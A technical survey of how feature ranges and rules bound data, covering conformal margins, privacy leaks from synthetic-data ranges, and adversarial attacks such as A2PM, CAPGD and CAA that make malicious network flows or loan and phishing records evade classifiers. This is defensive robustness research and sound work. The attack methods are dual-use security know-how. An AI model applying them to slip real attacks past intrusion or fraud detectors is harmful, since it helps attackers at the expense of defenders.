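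The minimum and maximum each depend on a single record, and if the data contain errors, that record is likely to be wrong. Suppose someone types Ana's 12 attempted questions as 120. The range for all four students becomes 14 to 120, and 94% of uniform draws from it exceed 20. Widening the range by a percentage makes this worse, since 5% of the range is now more than 5 questions.

More data does not solve the problem. If one record in 1,000 has a faulty value of this kind, a sample of 38 has about a 4% chance of containing one, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly does. Collecting more records brings the observed range closer to the true one if the records are clean, but occasional errors push it beyond the true range.

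The usual remedy is to replace the extremes with percentiles, which drops a few of the lowest and highest values. The coverage argument still works, because for any continuous distribution, if the $n$ values are in increasing order, the interval from the $r$-th to the $s$-th covers a new value with probability $(s-r)/(n+1)$ (see the review *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, 2020). With 999 records, the interval from the 10th to the 990th value covers a new value with probability 98%, and up to nine faulty values at each end cannot widen it.

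Dropping the lowest and highest value of each gene excludes too many new patients when classes are small. On the leukaemia data, if genes are independent, it would cut the share of new patients inside the box from 69% to 46% for ALL and from 40% to 13% for AML. However, keeping those values means that one bad measurement can stretch the box.

Known limits avoid the dilemma where they exist. A value of 120 must be a mistake because it exceeds the number of questions in the exam, so the program should apply that limit to the training data first and then to the widened range. Limits don't catch a wrong value that is still possible, such as Ana's 12 typed as 2.

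### Choosing the margin from held-out records

None of these corrections settles how wide the margin should be. A margin that makes up for a small sample should depend on how often real records fall outside the box. Held-out records, which play no part in building the box, measure exactly that. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns the measurement into a margin:

1. Build the feature box from one part of the records.
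2. Give each of the $m$ held-out records a score, the largest amount by which any of its features exceeds its range. A record inside the box gets a negative score that shows how far it is from the nearest side.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of new records, take the score at position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as Δ.
4. Widen every range by Δ, or narrow it if Δ is negative.

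*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of score to build boxes around predictions of several quantities at once. The method works because a new record's score is equally likely to take any position among the held-out scores, so it is at most Δ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

For the exam, the box from the four students runs from 12 to 19 attempted and from 5 to 17 correct. A new student with 15 attempted and 9 correct has a score of −3, and one with 9 attempted and 4 correct has a score of 3. Suppose nine held-out students have scores of −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3. To cover 80% of new students, the program widens the box by the eighth-lowest score, which is 1. To cover 90%, it widens the box by the ninth, which is 3.

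A single Δ for all features makes sense only if they have similar scales. The fifth gene varies far more than the second among AML records, so it would determine nearly every large score, and the second would get a far wider margin than it needs. *Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (2024) calls a box balanced if every feature has the same coverage, and notes that an unbalanced box can still meet its overall target. In the extreme case, all the ranges but one are unlimited and the remaining one accounts for every miss. Dividing each excess by the width of the feature's range before taking the largest removes most of the imbalance, and Δ then becomes a fraction of each width.

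In *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025), which also builds boxes with joint coverage, the guarantee holds only on average over new cases, so a box can cover 90% of patients and miss a small subgroup entirely. The guarantee also depends on the held-out sample. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), a rule set to reject 10% of ordinary records can easily reject more than 15% when it has 100 held-out records. With 1,600 held-out records, it is very unlikely to reject more than 12%, but a rule set to reject 1% can still reject more than 1.5%.

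Small datasets are again a problem. Covering 90% takes at least nine held-out records, and the AML class has 11 in training, so only two would remain to build the box. With more data the approach is practical. Henzinger and colleagues chose their margin similarly, by plotting warnings on new images against box size. With five familiar digits and five unfamiliar ones, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to eliminate false warnings. For traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they enlarged the boxes by 10%.

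Held-out coverage improves on a tolerance-based margin because it doesn't involve a network. But it measures only how many real records the box contains, not how much of the box is empty. With the records (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (1, 0) is one unit away from both, yet the box contains it at any margin of zero or more. For class boxes, counting the held-out records of other classes that fall in the same box also provides a check on labels. If the count is high, random points drawn from the box and given its class label will often be mislabeled.

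### Ranges in synthetic-data libraries

The same choice arises in software that generates synthetic tables, and most of it keeps to the observed range. Many such programs first divide the range between each numerical column's minimum and maximum into intervals called bins, usually of equal width. They then learn how often each bin occurs and pick new values inside the bins, so no synthetic value can leave the observed range. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Discrete*, found that the vast majority of the implementations they surveyed take the minimum and maximum directly from the training data, with between 8 and 50 bins.

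An outlier damages this design differently, by widening the bins. With Ana's 120 in the data and 20 equal bins, each bin is 5.3 questions wide, so Ben, Cho and Dev all fall into the first one. The generator can no longer distinguish 14 attempted questions from 19.

According to the *Range Extrapolation* page of SDV, a library for synthetic tables, its generators learn each column's range from the training data by default, and a paid add-on extends that range to limits the user writes into the table's description. In SDV's example, the training data cover users aged 25 to 60, and the extension allows ages 18 to 100. This is the known-limits approach, except that a person supplies the limits instead of a formula. Values in the extended part may be rare, so users can also request them explicitly. Raising the limit to 100 lets the generator produce a 95-year-old user, but gives it no evidence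 of what such users are like.

### What the extremes disclose

The observed range also reveals information about individuals, because its minimum and maximum are real people's values. This matters when an organisation releases synthetic data to avoid sharing the real records. Many generators come with a guarantee of differential privacy, which limits how much the output's probabilities can change when one record is added or removed. The limit is set by a number called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. (The privacy budget is also written as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) Using the exact maximum breaks the guarantee, because if one person holds that maximum, some synthetic values are possible with that person's record and impossible without it, which no finite privacy budget allows.

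Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested how much this reveals. They picked one wine from a dataset of 4,898 wines with 11 measurements each. Its values in two columns were 289 and 440, while the other wines reached only 146.5 and 366.5. They trained 200 generators with that wine in the data and 200 without it. An attacker saw only summaries of each synthetic dataset, such as every column's minimum, maximum and mean, and had to infer whether the wine was in the training data.

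When the ranges came straight from the data, the attack succeeded almost every time, whatever the generator and binning method. When the researchers supplied a fixed range from outside, or estimated the range in a differentially private way, the attacker did no better than guessing, with one exception. The attack also failed on a wine that was unusual but within the range of the others. Ganev and colleagues suspect that this attack, a popular one for testing generators, may succeed largely because of the ranges rather than the generators. They tested only this attack and two generators.

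The private estimate counts the values in bins whose edges grow exponentially, adds random noise to the counts, and takes the range spanned by the bins whose counts still pass a threshold. If the edges are powers of two, a large group of students who attempted 12 to 19 questions would get a range of 8 to 32. This range is wider than the data, so the private method also adds a margin. In the binning study, private ranges reduced the usefulness of the synthetic data by about 4% on average and cut the attack's success from 100% to about 50%, which is what guessing achieves. Ganev and colleagues recommend taking the range from a trustworthy outside source, such as a census codebook, when one exists, to save the privacy budget.

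Widening a feature's range $[l, u]$ by a fixed margin Δ does not hide the original limits. If a program draws many records uniformly from $[\,l-\Delta,\ u+\Delta\,]$, the largest draw comes very close to $u+\Delta$. Anyone who knows Δ can subtract it and recover $u$ almost exactly. In a class of 11 leukaemia patients, $u$ is one patient's gene measurement.

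## Intrusion detection: perturbations capped at each class's observed range

The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) randomly changes real records and moves any value that leaves its class's observed range back to the nearest end of that range. It does not widen the range, which would admit values that nobody has recorded. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) presents the method, designed for network intrusion detection, where a classifier labels traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The classifier works on flows, which are records that each summarise one connection between two machines, with features such as its duration, its packet rate and the port it connects to.

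### Traffic that can exist and attacks that still work

Vitorino and colleagues distinguish two levels of constraint. Domain constraints apply to every flow because they follow from how networks and protocols work. Class-specific constraints apply to one kind of attack, and a flow that breaks them may still be valid traffic but can no longer carry out that attack. Constraints at either level can limit a single feature or link several.

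Vitorino (2023), in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the levels with an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. The server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds, and the recorded flow leaves gaps of 20 to 30 seconds between packets. Suppose a program alters the shortest and longest gap, and every altered flow fools the classifier:

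| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | The attack still works |
| 18 s | 32 s | Possible traffic, but the server closes the connection |
| 26 s | 24 s | Impossible, since the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

Vitorino calls a flow valid if it meets the domain constraints, coherent if it meets those of its class, and realistic only if it does both. The flow with the 32-second gap is valid but incoherent. It is harmless, so the attack label is wrong, and a classifier trained on it learns to raise false alarms. Vitorino and colleagues also claim that unrealistic examples only harm training. Experiments on malware and botnets have tested this claim.

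A2PM relies on the class's observed range rather than a description of what an attack needs to work. That range excludes a 32-second gap if every recorded attack ran against a server with the same time limit, but attacks recorded against a server with a longer limit would widen the range to include the gap.

### The interval pattern

For each numerical feature, the program records the class's feature range, from $m$ to $M$. To change a value $x$, it draws a random ratio $r$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and computes

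$$P = (M - m)\, r, \qquad x' = \min\big(M,\ \max(m,\ x \pm P)\big)$$

The sign is random, except that the program always raises a value at or below $m$ and always lowers a value at or above $M$. Users can restrict chosen features to whole numbers and set the probability that a feature changes. *Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method*, the software's documentation page, also shows how to give a class its own patterns or turn off perturbation for a class.

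Suppose the flows of one class last from 20 to 120 seconds. The range is 100 seconds wide, so each change is between 10 and 30 seconds. If the program draws $r = 0.25$ for a flow of 100 seconds, subtracting gives 75 and adding gives 125, which the cap reduces to 120. A flow that already lasts 120 seconds can only get shorter.

Capping keeps every value inside the class's feature box, but the copy can still be far from the original and from most of the class. Suppose nearly all flows in the class last 20 to 25 seconds and one lasts 120. A 22-second flow then becomes either exactly 20 seconds, after capping, or between 32 and 52 seconds, where the class has no records. The one long flow sets the step size for all the others. If its duration is a recording error, that error both raises the cap and enlarges every step.

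### How the moving average can shrink the range

Network traffic changes over time, so A2PM can update its ranges as new batches of data arrive. With a momentum $k$ between 0 and 1, batch $i$ gives

$$m_i = k\, m_{i-1} + (1-k)\min(x_i), \qquad M_i = k\, M_{i-1} + (1-k)\max(x_i)$$

At $k = 1$ the first range never changes, and at $k = 0$ only the newest batch counts. Suppose $k = 0.5$, and durations run from 20 to 120 seconds in the first batch and from 40 to 80 in the second. The new minimum is $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 40 = 30$, and the new maximum is $0.5 \times 120 + 0.5 \times 80 = 100$. This range excludes some durations of real flows in the first batch. The program lowers the duration of a copy of the 120-second flow by 7 to 21 seconds and then applies the cap, so the copy lasts 99 or 100 seconds.

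The moving average also lags when traffic spreads out. If the second batch had run from 10 to 200 seconds, the new range would be 15 to 160, which excludes the longest new flows. A plain running minimum and maximum would avoid both problems, but a single outlier would widen the range permanently. The experiments took their ranges from whole datasets, so they give no evidence on which method is worse.

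### The combination pattern

Categorical features need a different rule, because no value lies halfway between two protocols. The combination pattern records which categorical values occur together in a class, then replaces a flow's values with another recorded combination, chosen at random. If users lock some features, the program chooses only among combinations that contain those features' current values.

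In one flow from an attack on household and other connected devices, A2PM changed the connection's state and history to a pair of values that other flows of the same class already had. Allowing only recorded combinations is much stricter than using a box. The box around the two passing exam records admits the impossible (14, 17), whereas a combination pattern over both features would admit only the two recorded pairs. However, the pattern never produces a new combination, even a possible one. That is tolerable for categories with a few dozen values, but measurements rarely repeat exactly, so for them the pattern would mostly return existing records.

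Users can chain patterns. Vitorino and colleagues describe a case in which a whole-number feature depends on two categories. A combination pattern picks a value that fits the categories, then an interval pattern shifts that value. But the patterns learn from the original data independently of each other, so the interval pattern caps the value at the range of the whole class, not the range for those two categories. The shifted value may therefore no longer fit the categories.

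### One published flow, checked by arithmetic

Vitorino and colleagues compared A2PM with two existing attacks designed for images. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) changes the few features that most affect the output, and OnePixel changes one. The team picked one flow at random from each of two datasets.

On the flow from an office network, JSMA produced one connection with two destination ports, 80 and 88, because each port has its own column of zeros and ones in the data and JSMA raised one column without lowering the other. Both image attacks also marked the flow as ending a connection that the network attack needed to keep open. On the flow from connected devices, both produced two contradictory connection states at once, and JSMA also assigned two protocols. A2PM avoided these errors by locking the port and protocol and replacing the other categories together.

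Vitorino and colleagues concluded that A2PM's version of the office flow was valid traffic, but no connection could have its features, because they imply two different packet counts and neither is a whole number. The original flow lasted 109.0 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which gives 9 packets. Its average gap between packets was 13.6 seconds, which gives 8 gaps and so also 9 packets. A2PM's version lasts 119.0 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, which gives 5.1 packets, but its average gap of 19.4 seconds gives about 7.1.

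The interval pattern changes each measurement separately, and in these experiments the combination pattern covered only the categories, so nothing kept duration, packet rate and average gap consistent with one another. The shortest gap could therefore have exceeded the longest, which is the error in Vitorino's example. The 2022 paper acknowledges that linked numerical features need both patterns and proposes a new pattern for them as future work.

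### Results on office networks and connected devices

The office data, CIC-IDS2017, held 1,138,612 flows of benign traffic and seven kinds of attack, with 83 features, 58 of them numerical. The data from connected devices, IoT-23, held 1,031,893 flows and three kinds of attack, with 42 features, 8 of them numerical. The team used 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing, and trained a small neural network and a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote, as classifiers.

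For adversarial training, A2PM took its ranges from the training data and added one altered copy of every malicious flow. For the attack, it took them from the test data and altered malicious flows for up to 50 iterations. Each numerical feature had a 60% chance of changing, and the combination pattern had a 40% chance of being used. The team measured accuracy on malicious flows only. Benign traffic made up 77% of the office data, so a classifier that missed every attack could have scored 77% on all flows.

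A targeted attack tries to make a malicious flow look benign. On the office data, both ordinary classifiers were more than 99% accurate before the attack. One iteration lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 15% and the forest's by about 33%, and after 50 iterations both were very low. Both did far better with adversarial training, and the forest's accuracy stayed at 99.91% throughout, the same as on unaltered flows.

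An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, including mistaking one kind of attack for another. It lowered the ordinary classifiers' accuracy on the office data by about 99%. The adversarially trained classifiers lost less than 2% per iteration, which can still add up over 50 iterations.

On the connected devices, the targeted attack worked more slowly. The ordinary neural network fell below 50% only at iteration 43, and the ordinary forest levelled off at about 86%. One likely reason is that A2PM could alter only 8 measurements instead of 58 and had locked more of the categories. Adversarial training raised the forest above 99%, but the neural network still missed many altered flows. Against the untargeted attack, adversarial training did not considerably improve either classifier.

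That last result may reflect problems with the labels as well as the classifiers. Unlike UnbiasedNets, A2PM does not remove overlaps between classes, so an altered flow can stay inside its own class's ranges and still fall among flows of another attack. The original label may then be wrong, and a reasonable answer from the classifier is counted as an error.

### Training and attacking with the same method

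The forest's 99.91% is evidence only that the forest recognises the kind of change it trained on, because A2PM made both the training copies and the attack. The copies and the attack used different flows, but the large classes have nearly the same ranges in both parts of the data, and the same rule produced the steps.

The attack is also weak for the size of the changes it allows. It alters a flow at random, checks the predicted label, and tries again if the classifier is still correct. A directed search, using the classifier's scores or structure, could look for the worst point within the same ranges, but the 2022 experiments did not include one. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network, trained on random noise, mostly failed against a directed attack, and a forest that withstands 50 random tries may also fail against one.

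The rarest attack type in the office data has 11 flows, about eight for training and three for testing. By the coverage formula, a range from eight flows contains a new value of a single feature 78% of the time, and there are 58 numerical features. The adversarial attack took its ranges from the three test flows alone. On any feature where those flows differ, at least two of the three values are at the ends of the range, so the program could only move them inwards.

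This tiny class also has a large effect on the reported average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks caught). The team weighted all eight classes equally, so this class's three test flows counted as much as tens of thousands from the most common attack. Missing one of the three lowers the average by 2.5 points, even if every other prediction is correct.

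### What later benchmarks found

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, tested four tree-based models on two datasets from connected devices, running the attack for up to 30 iterations. On the harder dataset, Bot-IoT, where the task was to tell malicious flows from benign ones, the attack cut one normally trained model's score to 26.04%. After adversarial training, three of the four models scored above 97%.

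Those scores again count only malicious flows, and just 477 of Bot-IoT's 668,522 flows are benign. A model that called every flow malicious would score 100%, so the scores cannot show whether adversarial training caused more false alarms.

Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) reported false alarms in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*. They compared four tree-based models on the 2017 office data, a corrected version of it, and HIKARI, a set of mostly encrypted traffic from 2021. They kept 24 time-related features and ran targeted attacks for at most 15 iterations. Without adversarial training, the attack reduced F1 to nearly zero in almost every case. The table gives F1 under attack, in percent, for the adversarially trained models.

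| Model | 2017 data | Corrected 2017 data | HIKARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8 | 99.5 | 81.9 |
| XGBoost | 86.3 | 99.8 | 61.8 |
| LightGBM | 84.0 | 92.4 | 27.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 74.5 | 97.3 | 63.1 |

Correcting the 2017 data raised ordinary models' F1 scores from about 90% to more than 99%, even without an attack. Clean records are especially important for a method that takes its limits from recorded extremes, although the benchmark doesn't separate the correction's effect on the ranges from its effect on the models.

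On HIKARI, one added copy per flow was not enough for three of the four models, even though A2PM again generated both the copies and the attack. Vitorino, Silva and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of recent attacks. The ordinary models detected only about 72% of malicious HIKARI flows before any alteration, so many of those flows already resembled benign traffic, and a change within the class's ranges could easily make the models classify others as benign.

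On the uncorrected 2017 data, adversarial training lowered the random forest's recall on unaltered flows from 88.59% to 74.30% and its false alarm rate from 2.76% to 0.18%. In the test data, that means roughly 11,400 more missed attacks and 6,750 fewer false alarms. Some security teams would accept this tradeoff, but the drop in recall doesn't support the benchmark's conclusion that adversarial training improved robustness without harming performance on regular traffic. On the corrected data and on HIKARI, the forest's recall barely changed.

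Work on other attack methods supports the concern behind A2PM, though not necessarily the A2PM paper's conclusions about every competing method. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on an older traffic dataset and discarded altered flows that broke the rules linking protocols, services and connection flags. Up to 80.3% of the altered flows broke these rules. Removing them cut the measured damage by between 52% and nearly 100% for most attacks.

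Yet Grini and colleagues rated JSMA the most practical of the seven because it changes few features. Vitorino and colleagues had rejected it after looking at one flow per dataset. Grini and colleagues' check also differs in that it converts yes-or-no columns to whole numbers before testing them, which can erase a small value in a second category. Their published filter has no rule linking durations, rates and packet counts, so it would not catch the error in A2PM's office flow.

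The testing tool in Silva's 2025 dissertation from the Porto group, *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, gives altered records less weight in its scoring if they are invalid or far from the original. Most existing methods produced no valid or realistic tabular records, and their success rate dropped once Silva adjusted the records to make them valid. Generative methods must also produce valid data, and *NetDiffuser* (2026), which generates adversarial traffic with a diffusion model, identifies and enforces the network's own constraints.

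## Tabular records: rules that link features

Every measurement in the office flow that A2PM altered was within the range for the flow's class, but together the measurements implied two different packet counts. Tables of loans, patients or websites have the same problem, because some columns follow from others and a range covers only one column at a time.

### A loan with every value in range

Take a made-up loan record and an altered copy of it:

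| Feature | Feature range | Real loan | Altered loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1,000 to 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly interest rate | 5% to 31% | 12% | 12% |
| Term in months | 36 to 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Monthly instalment | 20 to 1,700 | 332.14 | 250.00 |
| Open credit accounts | 1 to 40 | 7 | 16 |
| Total credit accounts | 2 to 80 | 15 | 15 |

Each altered value is plausible on its own, but the values contradict each other. Payments of 250 a month for 36 months total 9,000, less than the 10,000 borrowed, and a borrower with 15 accounts in total cannot have 16 open.

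The instalment on a fixed-rate loan follows from the amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{A\,r\,(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

For the real loan, $r$ is 0.01 and $t$ is 36, so the formula gives 332.14. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, uses this formula as a rule for Lending Club data, a public set of consumer loans.

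Random draws from a box almost never satisfy a rule of this kind. There are 168,000 amounts in whole cents between 20 and 1,700, and only one of them fits the other three values. Inequalities are easier to satisfy individually, but the chance of satisfying all of them falls as their number grows. If a random record had a 99% chance of meeting each of 360 rules, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only 2.7% of the time.

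Categories cause a different problem because each has its own column of zeros and ones. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images produced values as high as 247,739 in the columns for a network connection's state. A range check would reject those values but accept a connection that is half in one state and half in another.

### The constrained perturbation set

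The remedy is to write the rules into the definition of an allowed change. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define the changes that an attacker may make to a record $x$ as

$$\Delta_p(x) = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^d : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ x + \delta \models \Omega\}$$

Here $\Omega$ is a list of rules, and the symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". The experiments measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of squared changes, so all the features share one budget of 0.5. The list can contain four kinds of rule:

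| Kind of rule | What it limits | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Features the attacker cannot change | The lender's own risk grade |
| Boundaries | Lowest and highest value of a feature | Amount between 1,000 and 40,000 |
| Type | Whole numbers, categories or any number | Term is 36 or 60 months |
| Relations | Numerical links between features | Open accounts ≤ total accounts |

A feature box only sets bounds on individual features. Relations between features can use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and can be combined with "and" and "or". A rule can also refer to the record's original value. For botnet traffic, one such rule stops the attacker from reducing the number of connections, since the botnet still has to function.

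If the rules are correct, every real record satisfies them, so leaving a record unchanged is always allowed. If a wrong rule excludes a real record, the set of allowed versions of that record doesn't include the original.

Rules that link features keep a record valid, but they don't ensure that its original label is still correct. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes and the record is still possible, but the lender may now be right to refuse the loan.

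### Searching inside the rules

Under an equality such as the instalment formula, valid records lie on a thin surface, and a normal gradient step moves a record off it almost immediately. An earlier attack, CPGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss for each rule a record breaks, proportional to the size of the violation. A record with 30 open accounts out of 15 total accounts gets a larger penalty than one with 16. The attack then has to satisfy the rules and fool the classifier at the same time, and it usually fails at one of them.

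Simonetto and colleagues replaced CPGD with CAPGD, which also repairs the record after every step. If a rule requires a feature to equal an expression, CAPGD overwrites the feature with the expression's value. It halves its step size when progress stalls, and it runs from a random starting point as well as from the original record. One classifier detected 93.6% of phishing web addresses without an attack, 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

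Both attacks failed completely on the botnet data, which has 360 rules. The full attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), therefore runs a slower genetic search on every record where CAPGD fails. This gradient-free search keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that raise the classifier's error, stay close to the original and break few rules. CAA was the strongest attack in 17 of 20 settings and ran up to five times faster than the genetic search alone. On one botnet classifier, detection was 96.1% after CAPGD and zero after CAA.

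That difference matters because these experiments count an invalid altered record as a failed attack, so a weak search makes the classifier look robust. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers 61 attacks from 53 papers. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks, 13 adapt methods designed for images, usually by adding a repair step or a penalty. Only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code, which makes it hard to tell how strong most of them are.

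### Where the rules come from

Experts can write the rules by hand. In phishing data, for example, the hostname cannot be longer than the full URL, and a URL that contains "http" must contain a slash. A network packet on common ports holds at most 1,500 bytes. These rules do not depend on the data sample, but an expert has to think of each one.

Programs can also learn rules from data. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every rule of a certain form and deletes any that a training record breaks.

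Suppose each connection has two yes-or-no features, whether it uses the TCP protocol and whether its "urgent" flag is set. Only TCP connections have this flag. The training data hold two connections, one with neither property and one with both. Two rules survive:

- A connection with the urgent flag uses TCP.
- A connection that uses TCP has the urgent flag.

The protocol guarantees that any connection with the flag uses TCP, but the rule that every TCP connection has the flag is an accident of the sample. Adding an ordinary TCP connection without the flag to the sample would eliminate the accidental rule. However, one corrupted record of a non-TCP connection with the flag would eliminate the true rule, just as a single typing error can widen a feature range.

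Sheatsley and colleagues also proved that a learned rule set strict enough to guarantee that it accepts only valid records merely memorises the training records. They used the loosest rule set the algorithm can learn, because they wanted to test the least restricted attacker. A2PM's combination pattern deliberately memorises the category combinations in the training records.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), an attack system for tabular classifiers, uses denial constraints, a kind of rule from database research. A denial constraint lists comparisons that can't all hold for the same pair of records. For example, it could require that, of two loans with the same term and rate, the one with the larger amount doesn't have the smaller instalment. To test a new loan, the program compares it with recorded ones. Suppose the data contain two 36-month loans at 12%, one for 9,500 with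 an instalment of 315.54 and one for 10,500 with an instalment of 348.75. A loan of 10,000 with the same term and rate must then have an instalment between those two values. This excludes an instalment of 250 but allows 320, which the formula rules out.

The mining program keeps a denial constraint even if up to 1% of training pairs break it, so one corrupted record no longer causes it to discard a true rule. CaFA then alters a record, limiting each change to a thirtieth of the feature's range, and uses a logic solver to adjust as few features as possible until the record meets the mined rules. Because CaFA measures changes as a share of the range, it avoids the units problem that UnbiasedNets has with a single Δ.

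### Rules that are too loose or too strict

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested learned rule sets on a bank's customer records. They measured how many real test records each set accepted. Then they randomly altered real records to break one of four rules that earlier researchers had written for this dataset, and counted how many altered records each set rejected.

| Learned rule set | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
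|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

A loose set of rules accepts nearly every impossible record, so its users overestimate the attacker by counting attacks that could never happen. CaFA fooled the classifier with about 78% of records under a loose set and about 30% under a set close to the medium one. The large set rejects six out of seven real customers, so training data generated under it would include little beyond a few familiar types of customer. Even the medium set, which Ben-Tov and colleagues chose, rejects more than one real customer in ten.

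At least two of the four reference rules also describe the sample rather than general facts, although a person wrote them. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, but 0.2% of the bank's records break it. Another requires everyone in an administrative job to have a secondary education. It holds for every record in the data, but an administrator could have a degree.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also attacked the features of 11 phishing websites and tried to edit the actual pages to match. With the best attack variants, about 55% of the edited pages were feasible and evaded the detector. Adding the mined rules did no better than changing as few features as possible. The rules included the fact that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but not how the shares of different kinds of link on a page limit one another, and some altered records broke those limits.

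Researchers disagree about whether rules make classifiers safer. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules, and that enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of accuracy. They concluded that domains with such rules are naturally more robust than images. But their attacks on phishing detection succeeded 60% of the time, and the CaFA attack succeeded 87.6% of the time with the same type of rules. Much of the apparent protection came from weak attacks, though some is real, since CaFA succeeded less often as the rules improved.

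### Repairing a generator's output

A repair layer can enforce the rules on the output of a synthetic table generator that does not enforce them itself. For each feature, in a fixed order, the layer computes a lower and an upper limit from the rules and the features already processed, then moves the value to the nearest point within those limits.

Suppose a generator produces a customer with 9 total accounts, 12 open accounts, a mortgage of 150,000, card debt of 3,000 and total debt of 140,000. The layer processes total accounts first, so it keeps the 9 and lowers open accounts to 9. It also keeps the mortgage and card debt and sets total debt to their sum, 153,000.

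Rules that form a chain must be combined before the layer applies them. For example, open card accounts cannot exceed open accounts, and open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. If the layer has already set open card accounts to 8 and total accounts to 6, no number of open accounts satisfies both rules. The program therefore derives the implied rule that open card accounts cannot exceed total accounts, and the layer uses it to lower the 8 to 6 before setting open accounts. This always works with linear rules, because adding two linear inequalities to eliminate a shared feature gives another linear inequality.

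Gradients can pass through minimum and maximum operations, so the layer can be part of the generator during training. The generator then learns from its repaired records instead of having them corrected afterwards.

The order of repairs determines which feature changes, however, and starting with open accounts would have raised the total to 12 instead. Repaired values also cluster at the limits, so customers with all their accounts open become too common. Finally, the label may no longer be correct after the layer changes several values.

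The 2025 review describes an attack that adds a layer for linear rules after three standard table generators. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the one paper that compared several such models directly found that most generator-based attacks were still weaker than the best gradient or search attacks.

### TabularBench: the set-up

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the largest test of synthetic data under such rules, *TabularBench*, training more than 200 models on five datasets and attacking them with CAA.

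| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| LCLD | Predict unpaid loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | Detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WIDS | Predict deaths in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

The experiments used five neural networks designed for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs the parts of an input against one another. RLN and STG limit how much the network relies on each feature, and VIME first learns to fill in deliberately hidden values.

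For the credit data, the feature box is bounded by each feature's minimum and maximum in the training set, with no added margin. With 915,000 training loans and 28 features, at most 56 loans can hold an extreme value, so the box excludes at most about 0.006% of new loans, and widening it to allow for unseen values would be pointless.

Five of the six methods that supplied synthetic data are generators (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE). Each produced 100 times as many records as the real dataset, or 1,143,000 for the phishing data. The sixth method, Cutmix, builds a new record from two real records of the same class, taking half the features from each.

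During training, every batch of real records came with an equally large random batch of synthetic ones. For adversarial training, the program attacked half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones. Testing used only real records.

### TabularBench: accuracy without synthetic data

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent on unaltered records, then under attack.

| Network | Training | CTU | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
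|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Ordinary | 95.3 / 95.3 | 69.5 / 7.9 | 93.6 / 8.9 | 75.5 / 45.9 |
| TabTransformer | Adversarial | 95.3 / 95.3 | 73.9 / 70.3 | 93.9 / 56.7 | 77.3 / 65.1 |
| RLN | Ordinary | 97.8 / 94.1 | 68.3 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 10.8 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
| RLN | Adversarial | 97.3 / 97.1 | 69.5 / 63.0 | 95.2 / 56.2 | 78.0 / 66.6 |
| VIME | Ordinary | 95.1 / 40.8 | 67.0 / 2.4 | 92.5 / 49.5 | 72.3 / 50.3 |
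| VIME | Adversarial | 95.1 / 94.0 | 65.5 / 10.4 | 93.4 / 69.8 | 72.1 / 52.1 |
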